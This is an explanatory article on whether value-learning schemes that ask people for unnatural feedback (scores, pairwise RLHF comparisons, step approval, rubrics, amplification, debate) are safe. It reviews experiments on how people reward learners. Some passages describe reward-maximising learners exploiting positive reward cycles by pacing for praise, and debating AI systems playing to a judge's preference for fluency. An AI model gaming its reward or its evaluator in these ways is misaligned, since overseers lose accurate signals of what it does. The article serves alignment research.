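# Whether value learning schemes that require unnatural human feedback are safe

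## What counts as unnatural human feedback, and which schemes ask for it?

Value learning is any process by which a machine comes to represent or pursue what people consider good and bad, using evidence that people provide. That evidence could be a demonstration of a task, a score out of five, a choice between two answers, or an attempt to switch the machine off. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who argued in 2011 that a machine built to maximise rewards could pursue them at the expense of the values they were meant to promote. Dewey's alternative was a machine that assigns a probability to each goal in a pool of possible goals and judges its actions against all of them.

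People take this indirect route because they can seldom write down what they want. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that users understand the purpose of a task only implicitly, and they split the problem in two. They first use a sample of the user's judgements to train a reward model, a program that predicts how favourably the user would judge a given piece of behaviour. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of higher reward, with the reward model supplying the reward. The user doesn't have to comment on everything the agent does, which would be infeasible because such agents can need weeks of play to learn one Atari game. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that developers use to fine-tune language models, has this structure, and its human judgements are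 usually comparisons.

The overseer is the person or group whose judgements supply the training signal. Leike and colleagues' plan assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Part of the first assumption is that overseers will judge in the way the algorithm expects, and much of the plan depends on it.

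A judgement is not yet a value. To get from one to the other an algorithm needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's values produce the feedback it receives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned one such assumption into a general recipe. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and they suppose that people pick better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

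$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

Here *r* is the reward function that the person has in mind and *C* is the set of things the person could have done. The "grounding" ψ is a rule that turns each option into a course of behaviour for the robot, which the recipe needs because only behaviour has a reward. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one course of behaviour is worth one unit more than its only rival, the person picks it half the time when β is 0, about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 5. After observing a choice, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to favour the reward functions that would make that choice likely.

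The recipe is almost trivial for a comparison of two clips, since the options are the two clips. For some other kinds of feedback, nobody can see the options. When a person switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be switching it off and doing nothing, and they ground "off" in the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still. The robot can then infer that the person preferred it standing still to what it was about to do. They ground a punishment in the path the person expected to see, so a scolding means that the person would rather the robot had followed that path. They also warn that an unobserved set of options is risky, because the algorithm may assume the wrong set. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the recipe to define six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching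 for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and switching off.

### Natural and unnatural feedback

The distinction between natural and unnatural value learning comes from Chris van Merwijk's March 2022 post *Natural Value Learning*. Van Merwijk calls value learning natural to the extent that people play the same role in it as they do when socialising other people, mostly children.

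Van Merwijk draws three contrasts between natural and unnatural value learning. First, in natural value learning people do the kinds of things they already do with children, while in unnatural value learning they take on a significantly different role. Second, the natural process adapts to people, while people have to adapt to the unnatural one. Third, a layperson watching the natural process would find it familiar and could follow it by analogy with human cases, but would find the unnatural process alien, and anyone who relied on habits from raising children would go wrong in important ways. The third contrast bears most directly on safety because it implies a testable prediction that untrained people who use an unnatural scheme will be misled by their habits.

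Van Merwijk illustrates the contrasts with three deliberately comic scenarios and says they are not meant to be realistic or desirable. In the least natural one, a superintelligent system scans the internet, models human minds, predicts what humanity would want if it were smarter, and carries that out. In a somewhat more natural one, a laboratory trains agents in simulation and hires thousands of people to score the agents' behavior on screens, one example at a time. Many of the examples are bizarre because other AI systems have searched for cases in which the agents behave strangely. The scorers must also rate descriptions of the agents' reasoning. In the most natural one, household robots and office assistants start out cautious and learn norms from the annoyance of ordinary customers, such as leaving a plate alone while someone is still eating from it.

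These scenarios do not quite fall on one scale. Nobody gives feedback in the scenario with the superintelligent system, so no overseer can make a mistake, though other things might go wrong. The scoring laboratory departs from ordinary life in several ways (the pace, the strangeness of the cases, the use of scores, the reading of machine reasoning), and some of these could be harmful and others harmless. Even the household robots differ from child-rearing in one respect, since they pool the reactions of a great many strangers. Two narrower terms are therefore useful. Natural feedback is the kind people give when they teach or correct other people without special instruction. Unnatural feedback requires people to play a different role, or behave differently, than they do in that setting.

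Van Merwijk claims only that naturalness seems to be related to how reliable a scheme will be, so people should be warier of a proposal the more unnatural it is, though they need not reject it. Van Merwijk acknowledges not arguing for this in the post, and relies instead on a background view that human values are fragile and that nobody understands in any detail how brains represent or learn them.

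Van Merwijk gave a fuller reason in the comments, replying to a sceptical reader. People already have a way of giving feedback that other people understand and that works fairly well, and van Merwijk thinks it suits the form in which brains hold values. If a scheme asks for feedback in a form that does not suit how brains hold values, some of what people know may be lost. Whether the feedback feels natural is only a proxy for this fit. Van Merwijk was never happy with the word "natural" and suggested that "human-adapted" might have been better. The concern is about the format of the feedback, not the choice of learning algorithm.

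The argument is incomplete, which van Merwijk acknowledges by calling the loss a concern rather than a certainty. There is also some tension in it. If nobody knows how brains hold values, there is reason to be cautious about new channels, but it is also hard to know that the everyday channel fits as well as the argument requires. Other readers raised different objections, including that ordinary upbringing does not reliably produce trustworthy people.

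### Three ways for harm to arise

Other things could go wrong besides lost information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as a running example, and a variation on it illustrates these other problems. Suppose the robot's maker asks the owner to score every cleaning job from 1 to 5 against a fixed standard. The robot mops the kitchen well and then drags the wet mop across the carpet.

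Overseer error occurs when the overseer gives feedback other than what the scheme asks for, or judges wrongly while following it. For example, the owner might give the robot's cleaning a 4 because last week's was worse and the robot seems to be improving. Interpretation error occurs when the algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from feedback because its human model is wrong. A strict owner might properly give a 2 to anything short of spotless, but an algorithm that assumes all owners use the scale alike would conclude that the job was a disaster. Information loss occurs when something the overseer knows about what is good never reaches the training signal because the feedback format can't express it. Even if the owner and the algorithm agree on what a 2 means, the rating can't show that the carpet was the only problem and the kitchen was fine.

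Whether a mistake counts as overseer error or interpretation error depends on what the scheme asked for. If the maker had asked only for the owner's reaction, the encouraging 4 would be a good answer, and the fault would lie with the algorithm for treating it as a measurement. The two errors are easy to confuse in practice, since both show up only as a number that misleads the robot, but they have different remedies. Training overseers may fix the encouraging 4, and a better human model may fix the misread 2, but neither helps the owner who had no way to mention the carpet.

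Jeon and colleagues give a small, exact example of information loss, though they present it to explain what feedback teaches, not to criticise it. A robot must cross a grid to reach a goal, and there is a rug in the way. Its unknown reward function has three weights, for avoiding the rug, staying clean and reaching the goal. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that goes round the rug. That choice rules out the half of the possible reward functions that favour walking over the rug. It teaches the robot nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. The person may care far more about the goal than about the rug, but cannot show that through this comparison. A demonstration in the same grid is more informative, because the person could also have taken paths that miss the goal.

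Van Merwijk's stated reason concerns information loss. The wider worry, that people in an unfamiliar role will make mistakes, concerns overseer error, and evidence for one problem is not necessarily evidence for the other. The following sections are organized around the threefold division, which is not van Merwijk's.

### What the main schemes ask of people

With scalar reward, the simplest kind of feedback to request, the overseer watches a stretch of behaviour and scores it on a fixed scale, and the algorithm uses the score as reward or fits a reward model to it. It is hard to know what the number measures. Leike and colleagues list separate lines of work that treat the person's signal as a score, a value or an advantage. In reinforcement learning, a value is how well the learner can expect to do from a given point on, and an advantage is how much better an action is than what the learner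 would normally do at that point. A dog owner who says "good" may mean any of these and never has to decide which, but an overseer has to choose one meaning and keep to it across thousands of clips.

RLHF avoids the drifting scale by using comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model so that the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones, typically using the formula above with two options in the set. They then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters often work under written guidelines, which might cover how to trade helpfulness against length or how to treat a dangerous request. Where the guidelines differ from a rater's own taste, the rater is supposed to follow the guidelines, and so has to judge as somebody else would.

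Metz and colleagues report that pairwise preferences have become so common that people use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences alone, and they consider the format very limited. One choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. In the basic version, a rater who finds both answers bad for different reasons can send the same bit as a rater who finds both excellent and slightly prefers the first.

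Demonstrating a task, in its standard form, is close to natural feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour serves that reward function well, so the person only has to perform the task properly. Assistance games change the person's job. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets up a two-player game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The person's best move is then sometimes a worse way of doing the task, because a detour can teach the robot more than the direct route would. The paper therefore advises designers to expect users to depart from expert demonstrations. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that someone who wants to teach a robot optimally has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, which could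 well be harder than ordinary good performance.

How much this matters depends on what happens when the human and the robot have different ideas about the teaching. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, examined two such cases, with very different results. In one, a food preparation game called ChefWorld, the robot had to infer the recipe and assumed that the human player was teaching it. Hadfield-Menell paired the robot with a player who simply pursued reward and ignored it. The team still did well, because teaching in that game mostly meant breaking ties between actions that were equally good for the dish, so a player who wasn't trying to teach behaved much as the robot expected.

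In the other case, the human player's actions did nothing except inform the robot. The two faced a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The human saw the payouts, and the robot pulled the levers. If the human asks for the same machine again after a payout and a random one otherwise, a robot that knows this code can work out every payout and learn as fast as a single player could. But the reverse code works equally well, and a robot that knows only that the human is communicating can't tell which code is in use. If it decodes with the wrong one, the pair can end up with the worst possible result. These are theoretical results about idealised players in small games, so they shouldn't be used to estimate failure rates. They do suggest that the unnatural feedback to worry about is the purely communicative kind, such as a button press or a score, because a misunderstanding does limited harm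 when the person's actions are worth something in themselves.

Some schemes ask the overseer to approve single steps rather than judge outcomes. The overseer looks at one line of a proof, or one action of a software agent, and decides whether it was sensible without waiting to see how it turns out. An agent trained this way gets no extra reward for reaching a good result by a route nobody would have approved. However, this makes the overseer responsible for credit assignment, the problem of deciding, for example, which of the couple of hundred moves in a game of Go led to the win. Leike and colleagues want the user to judge only outcomes and leave credit assignment to the agent. Approving steps also requires the overseer to have a fair idea of what good behaviour looks like at each point. Leike and colleagues make this complaint about demonstrations and about value and advantage feedback,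 and they add that agents which follow such guidance typically do not get far beyond human performance.

An overseer may also have to judge things that have not happened. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback on behaviour the person has observed from feedback on hypothetical behaviour, which may not resemble anything the agent would do on its own. Hypothetical cases let the person disapprove of a disaster before it happens, but she has to imagine the consequences. If she only reads about the agent mopping her carpet, she has to predict how much she would mind, which she would know if she had watched it happen.

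Rubrics and principles ask for feedback on whole classes of imagined cases rather than single ones. The overseer writes a rule, or a checklist with points attached, and a program applies it to behaviour that the overseer will never see. Metz and colleagues give the example of Constitutional AI, which uses high-level written rules to help train a language model. People do teach one another rules, but they seldom have to write rules that will work without later correction. For example, a parent who bans phones at the table can lift the ban when a grandparent is in hospital.

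Hadfield-Menell would have the algorithm correct for some of the flaws in a written objective. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the objective as evidence of what the person wanted in the settings where they tested it, and remains uncertain about other settings. For example, suppose a coffee-making robot has a written objective that covers taste, cost and caffeine, and its owner tested that objective only on legal purchases. A robot that took the objective literally would buy beans on the black market to save money, while one that used inverse reward design would have reason to hesitate.

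The most elaborate schemes exist because some work is too complicated for anyone to check directly. Leike and colleagues propose applying reward modelling recursively, so that agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. In amplification, a person asked whether a bridge design is safe splits the question into parts, such as whether the ground will bear the load. Copies of an AI assistant answer the parts, perhaps after splitting them again, and the person combines the answers. Developers can then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with that better assistant. No one person has to understand the whole design, and some versions prevent anyone from doing so by showing each participant only a fragment.

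In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. The scheme depends on how the judge decides, because the debaters have a reason to show whatever qualities the judge favors, whether those are truthfulness and usefulness or fluency.

Amplification and debate probably suffer less from interpretation error than a scheme built on scores. They mostly use ordinary language, and a system that learns by imitating human reasoning can come to understand what people mean without a formula for it. Overseer error seems to be the larger worry for both, because each relies on people keeping to a role that few of them have played before.

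Almost all of these schemes also require people to give feedback on request, whereas in ordinary life people speak up when something annoys or pleases them and let the rest go by. Metz and colleagues call volunteered feedback proactive and feedback in answer to a query reactive. They point out that when people are free to speak, their silence can count as agreement and their comments deserve extra weight. A chatbot user who bothers to click a thumbs-down probably feels strongly, but the same click from a hired rater who has to rate every item may not reflect any particular feeling.

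The table below compares what the eight schemes require. Its last column describes people's habits based on everyday observation. Studies of how people teach, covered in the next section, support some of these habits better than others.

| Scheme | What the person must do | What the person must refrain from | Ordinary habit this opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | Put a number on each stretch of behaviour, always on the same scale | Scoring effort or progress; marking harder as the learner improves | Praising to encourage, and expecting more from a learner who is doing well |
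| Pairwise comparison under written guidelines (RLHF) | Pick the better of two outputs by somebody else's criteria | Rejecting both; giving reasons; following personal taste against the guidelines | Reacting to one thing at a time and saying what is wrong with it |
| Informative demonstrations (assistance games) | Act so that the robot learns the most, with its way of learning in mind | Simply doing the task in the best way | Getting on with the job and leaving the onlooker to work it out |
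| Approval of single steps | Judge each step on what anyone could have known at the time | Letting the result colour the verdict | Judging decisions by how they turned out |
| Hypothetical cases | Imagine the behaviour and its consequences, then judge | Waiting to see what happens | Reacting to events |
| Rubrics and principles | State rules in advance for cases that the author will not see | Making exceptions as cases come up | Teaching by example and patching the rule when it fails |
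| Amplification | Split a question, direct assistants, combine their answers | Settling the whole question alone; in some versions, looking beyond one fragment | Taking in the whole situation before giving an opinion |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI systems argued better | Rewarding charm or fluency; deciding on grounds that neither side raised | Checking for oneself, and trusting speakers by reputation |

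Each scheme in the table fixes the form of the feedback in advance. A person teaching another person switches between forms without much thought, perhaps demonstrating for a while and then stating a rule, and the switch can be informative. Lunging to grab a child's hand, for example, conveys something about the stove that a calm explanation would not. Jeon and colleagues model this by treating the person's choice among kinds of feedback as evidence about the reward function and giving that choice its own rationality parameter. A scheme that offers overseers only one form of feedback cannot collect that evidence.

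## How do people teach and correct when left to themselves?

People who can choose how to respond to a learner switch between forms of feedback, and they seem to do so fairly regularly. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed online participants six videos, each about twenty seconds long, of a robot arm preparing a salad. In two of them the arm added the right ingredient. In the others it failed to grip the cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, spilled onion outside the bowl, or added dishwasher pods. One group of 32 people could either judge the robot "good" or "bad" or pick a movement for it to make, such as opening the gripper, and they marked the stretch of video they were responding to. They tended to judge the successes and pick movements after the errors. They also marked shorter stretches for errors than for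 successes, and the worse they rated the error, the shorter the stretch.

Another 30 people typed whatever feedback they liked. They wrote more about failures than about successes, but many of them only named the error and didn't say how to fix it. A few were encouraging. One told the robot that had missed the tomatoes "you'll get it next time". A program that sorts comments into praise and criticism could easily count that as praise.

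The dishwasher pods were an exception in the first group. Participants rated this the worst error, yet they answered it with a plain "bad" more often than the other three errors. One participant explained that the problem wasn't the robot's movements but that it lacked a concept, which movement instructions would be a poor way to teach. The choice between judging and instructing therefore carried information about what kind of mistake the person thought the robot had made. If participants could only have answered "good" or "bad", their feedback would not have distinguished the pods from the missed tomatoes.

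People may rarely teach by praise and blame alone. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which people taught a complex task to a fake learning program that a human was secretly operating. The teachers could demonstrate, give examples of a concept, test the program, or reward it. Nobody taught by reward alone, and those who used reward nearly always did so after some other kind of teaching. A scheme that collects only scores therefore relies entirely on a kind of teaching that people usually use only after others.

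### What people put into a reward

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people teach when a reward signal is nearly all they have. Their 18 participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Sophie learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. At any moment a participant could send her a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback and forbade participants to tell Sophie what to do.

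Seventeen of the 18 succeeded, so untrained people can teach this way. But while Q-learning treats a reward as feedback on what has just happened, 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie, when she had done nothing with it that deserved a reward. Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these people meant something like "use this next". For eight participants, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used. Many participants confirmed in interviews that they had been trying to point her towards the right thing, though others said they had never understood what the object rewards were for.

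The software ignored the choice of object and treated every message as an ordinary reward for the state of the kitchen, so a person who meant "pick up the bowl" was rewarding Sophie for whatever she had just done. This was overseer error, since the instructions had asked for feedback, but the participants weren't being careless. They had something useful to say, and rewards were their only way to say it. Many noticed that the object rewards had no special effect and used them less as the session went on.

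Participants also gave mostly positive rewards, at an average of 69.8 per cent per person. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most participants already leaned towards positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, when she was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations and do not decide between them. People may have been encouraging her, and several said they expected her to learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no visible reaction to them. Knox and colleagues later ran two experiments in which undergraduates trained a program to play Tetris, and praise outweighed punishment in both.

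### Rewards as incentives and as messages

An owner who gives a dog a biscuit might be making the behaviour worth repeating, or might be telling the dog that it got something right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated which of these people do in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The two look the same when the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever once, because both call for a biscuit after the press. They can call for different rewards when the task has several steps and the learner can go back to an earlier one.

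Suppose a dog at point A in a garden should walk to B and then into the house, where the episode ends. The owner gives +1 for each correct step and nothing when the dog steps back from B to A.

A learner that treats feedback as an incentive tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The value it gives to taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t* is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

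*f* is the teacher's feedback, π is a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation), and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far in the future it comes. With a discount of 0.9, a dog that goes to B and then into the house earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But it could also step back from B to A and collect the first reward again. Pacing between A and B forever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so a reward maximiser never enters the house.

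Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, an idea they take from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In their strict definition, it is a course of behaviour that returns to an earlier state, departs from the target behaviour at some point, and earns more reward than the target behaviour would.

The owner can remove the cycle by changing the rewards. At B, going in earns 1. Stepping back brings a penalty *p* and returns the dog to A, where it can still earn 1.9 one step later. Stepping back is therefore worse than going in only if −*p* + 0.9 × 1.9 is less than 1, which requires a penalty above 0.71, so a mild scolding is not enough.

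| Owner's feedback | Earned by going in | Earned by pacing forever | What a reward maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each correct step, nothing for stepping back | 1.9 | 5.26 | Paces |
| +1 for each correct step, −0.5 for stepping back | 1.9 | 2.89 | Paces |
| +1 for each correct step, −1 for stepping back | 1.9 | 0.53 | Goes in |
| +1 for entering the house, nothing otherwise | 0.9 | 0 | Goes in |

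The result also depends on how impatient the dog is. If the discount factor is below about 0.62, the dog goes into the house even without a penalty, because the second round of praise is too far off to be worth the wait. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. A dog that has ten steps and does not discount at all will do four laps between A and B and enter the house on the last step.

The other kind of learner treats feedback as evidence about a target policy π\*, meaning what the teacher wants it to do in each situation. It starts with a probability for each possible target and updates these by Bayes' rule as the history *h* of states, actions and feedback grows:

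$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

This requires an assumption about how the teacher gives feedback. In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback *f* runs from −1 to 1. Its likelihood is 1/(1 + e^(−2*f*)) if the action was the one the teacher wanted and 1/(1 + e^(2*f*)) if it was not. Suppose the dog at B starts with even odds that the owner wants it to go in or go back. A single +1 for going in raises the probability of "go in" to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. Silence after a step back does not change the odds. Further praise for walking from A to B makes the dog more certain that this step is right, but gives it no reason to go back and repeat the step. This dog therefore goes in after the same feedback that keeps the other dog outside.

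### How people rewarded virtual dogs and children

Ho and colleagues reasoned that people who intend rewards as incentives should avoid such cycles, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them. They tested this with about 740 online participants, using a slightly larger garden with nine tiles in a grid. The learner had to reach the house, two tiles up and two tiles right of its starting point, without stepping on the four garden tiles in the bottom right corner.

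In the first experiment, 39 people with usable data responded to 24 dogs, each making one of the possible moves. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (coded −1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Afterwards they said whether a dog would prefer certain sequences, such as two scoldings followed by two praises, to being left alone. Ho and colleagues used these answers to decide whether the loops that crossed the garden would attract a dog, so they did not have to assume that a treat is worth exactly twice as much as praise. Thirty-six of the 39 participants created at least one positive reward cycle. A lap that followed the path almost to the door and came back through the garden earned 1.20 on average, which is more than a treat. Ho and colleagues also calculated how a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0.99 would best respond to each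 person's feedback, and for 38 of the 39 it would go round in circles.

The wording of the scale made no detectable difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale of only physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a scale of scolding and praise. Thirty-six of 40 people in the first group created cycles, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

The first experiment complicates any plan to simply swap one kind of learner for the other. Fifteen people did roughly what the message model assumes, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. But another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. They appear to have been commenting on where the dog was allowed to be. Neither model had predicted this pattern. A learner that treated each reward as a judgment of the move would conclude from their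 feedback that walking backwards was correct.

These people never saw a dog learn, and teachers may reward intermediate steps generously at the start, then withdraw the rewards once the pupil has mastered the task. In the second set of experiments, participants trained one dog over several "days", and Ho and colleagues had programmed it to improve whatever anyone did. On the last day it walked the lap through the garden. After two days of perfect performance, 37 participants still gave the lap an average total of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 participants and seven perfect days, the average total fell to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

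This is the result least favourable to the claim that people use rewards purely as messages, because it suggests that they eventually withdraw enough reward for this loop to stop yielding a net gain. Ho and colleagues reply that other loops may have remained, and that anyone trying to remove this one could have made its net reward clearly negative much sooner. They also found that praise for the correct intermediate steps was still well above zero at the end. The reply seems reasonable, since a real reward maximiser would probably never have reached the seven perfect days.

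The third set of experiments is the most informative, because the learners responded to the feedback. Three groups of 180 people each trained one of six algorithms for ten days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two inferred the target policy. Participants believed that their bonus depended on how well the learner did on its own afterwards. The first group trained dogs that moved at random one time in five, and the second trained dogs that never did. The third trained Alex, a four-year-old with muddy shoes, to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor rather than across the white carpet.

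People taught all of the learners to stay on the path, but not always to complete the whole task. People whose learner inferred the target usually got it to the goal, and they were significantly more successful than the others in all three groups. The reward maximisers tended to wander along the path collecting praise. Their teachers did not cut the praise in response, and in the two groups that trained dogs they gave slightly more of it to some of the maximisers. The algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach.

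Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher that gave a high reward for reaching the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six algorithms learned the task from this teacher, and its feedback was no more complicated than what the human participants gave, so the task itself was not the problem.

Positive reward cycles do not prove that people mean rewards as messages, since someone trying to set incentives and doing it badly would create them too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make this mistake. The third set of experiments counts against the incompetence explanation, because participants could watch the loops happen and carried on as before. However, a person may see a dog wandering about and not know why. The two explanations are equally bad for a scheme that adds up rewards,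 but they differ in what might fix the problem. Someone who misunderstands incentives might improve after an explanation, whereas someone with a habit of commenting has to suppress it every time.

*Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* offers some evidence that people use feedback to communicate, from a task that doesn't involve following a path. Teachers used only evaluative feedback to guide naive learners' choices in what the paper calls a complex conceptual space. They tended to arrange their feedback to reduce uncertainty and establish common ground, as someone trying to communicate would. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

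### What people compare the learner with

If a reward is a message, it need not mean "this is correct". *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people can praise or punish the same step, depending on what the learner did before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by an unnecessarily long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw one of these behaviours for two rounds, then saw the dog take the long route in the third.

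MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright, and −10.8 when it had been good. The step was identical in all three cases, so a fixed reward for each state and action could not have produced these averages.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback resembles an advantage in the reinforcement-learning sense:

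$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

*Q* is the value of taking the action and then carrying on as usual, and *V* is the value of carrying on as usual from the start. Feedback of this kind shrinks towards zero as a good action becomes routine. It can turn negative for an action that used to be an improvement, once the learner knows a better one.

The fit is imperfect. When an alright dog takes the alright route again, its first step has zero advantage because the dog is doing what it normally does, yet participants gave that step −18.3. They may have expected progress and punished the lack of it, or they may have had the better route in mind. Still, the idea that people evaluate a learner relative to its current ability has lasted. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which classifies methods for adding guidance to a learner's rewards,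 treats human feedback as information about the learner's policy, not as a reward to maximise.

This habit directly causes errors in a scheme that asks overseers to score behaviour on a constant scale. The owner who gave the cleaning robot an encouraging 4 was doing much the same as the participants with the bad dogs. Two careful overseers could judge the same clip in opposite ways because they had watched different clips before it.

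### How often people respond

A learner that relies on feedback also needs it to continue, and studies conflict on whether it does. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on, and note that either fatigue or satisfaction could explain the decline. Thomaz and colleagues also expected a decline, but their participants gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session. The average was 0.77 rewards per action. Some of their analyses cover only the 13 people who taught the task successfully and had no software fault, so the trend rests on very few people.

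Participants in that experiment said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Sophie tended to show what she had learned only after a restart, so her progress seemed to come in jumps. Perhaps people respond more when they discover they are having an effect and less once the learner no longer needs them. That would fit both sets of findings, though neither experiment tested it. Such a pattern would suit standard reinforcement learning poorly, because it benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

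Knox and colleagues tried to influence directly how often people give feedback. Undergraduates trained a Tetris program that learned to predict their immediate response to each placement of a piece and chose the placement with the best predicted response. In one experiment, 27 students knew that they were teaching the program and 30 believed that they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the programs they trained played about equally well. For both measures, statistical comparisons favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one. This is mildly reassuring for schemes in which overseers rate recorded behaviour, although people have little room to show a teaching style when they can give only a crude signal for good and bad Tetris placements.

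The other experiment had 79 students. For some of them, the program was designed to play worse whenever their feedback tailed off, to prompt them to give more. Knox and colleagues state in their introduction that this increased the frequency of feedback, but the full sample showed no significant difference. An effect appeared only when they excluded the students whose programs played badly, along with anyone matched to one of those students. This left 36 people, and even among them the effect was marginal. In the full sample, the programs designed to play worse when feedback dropped also ended up playing worse than the others.

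Knox and colleagues changed the instructions between the experiments. The first set told students to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move, and the second told them to press it if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish. Students gave feedback less often under the second set. This was not a randomised comparison, but it suggests that a small change in wording can change what silence means. An algorithm that counts silence as approval would have to account for which instructions the overseer had read.

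### From skills to values

Nearly all of these experiments concern small skills, such as crossing nine tiles or stacking blocks. Most of the participants were adults recruited online, who spent a short time with an imaginary pupil and had little reason to care what happened to it. Most importantly, the experimenter had usually told them the right answer. But an overseer judging whether an AI system gave good advice about a family quarrel may not know the right answer, and other overseers may disagree.

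The settings are also only partly natural, because people don't correct children with a slider. This matters less for studying overseer error, since a scheme that collects scores puts people in much the same position, but it limits what the results can show about ordinary upbringing. Ho and colleagues point out that real dogs and children are good at getting rewards, so if people teach them as they taught the virtual ones, either the teaching doesn't work or the pupils understand rewards as messages. They think the second is likely, but they leave open whether some parents create reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

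A few results concern values more directly. Huang and colleagues cite work by Chi and Malle (2023) in which people teaching social norms to artificial agents gave fewer instructions as the agents made fewer inappropriate responses. Ho and colleagues review experiments in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they had understood the punishment as a message. They also describe work by Meyer in which learners who believed that the teacher already knew their ability could take praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Unlike a program that adds up scores, human pupils seem to consider what the teacher was thinking.

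These studies measured how people felt about rewards and punishments, not whether anyone learned a value correctly from them. The evidence also covers only some of the habits that unnatural schemes work against. There is fairly good evidence that people praise to encourage, expect more of a learner who is doing well, and want to say what went wrong. None of these experiments tested whether people who approve single steps let the eventual result influence their judgment, or whether people who judge a debate rely on the speakers' reputations.

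## What goes wrong when an algorithm misreads the feedback it gets?

An overseer may praise a learner to encourage it, or grade it more harshly as it improves. An algorithm could allow for these habits if its model of human behavior included them. Interpretation error arises when the model leaves them out. Some wrong assumptions are nearly harmless, while others lead the algorithm to the opposite of what the person wants.

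### From a choice to a value

Most of these algorithms use some version of the formula in Jeon and colleagues' recipe, which is known as the Boltzmann model. Combined with Bayes' rule, it turns a choice into a probability for each reward function:

$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))} \cdot P(r)$$

*P(r)* is how plausible the reward function seemed beforehand. For tasks with several steps, the usual version replaces the reward of an option with the total reward the person could expect from taking it and then acting perfectly. The algorithm therefore assumes that people plan perfectly and make only random mistakes.

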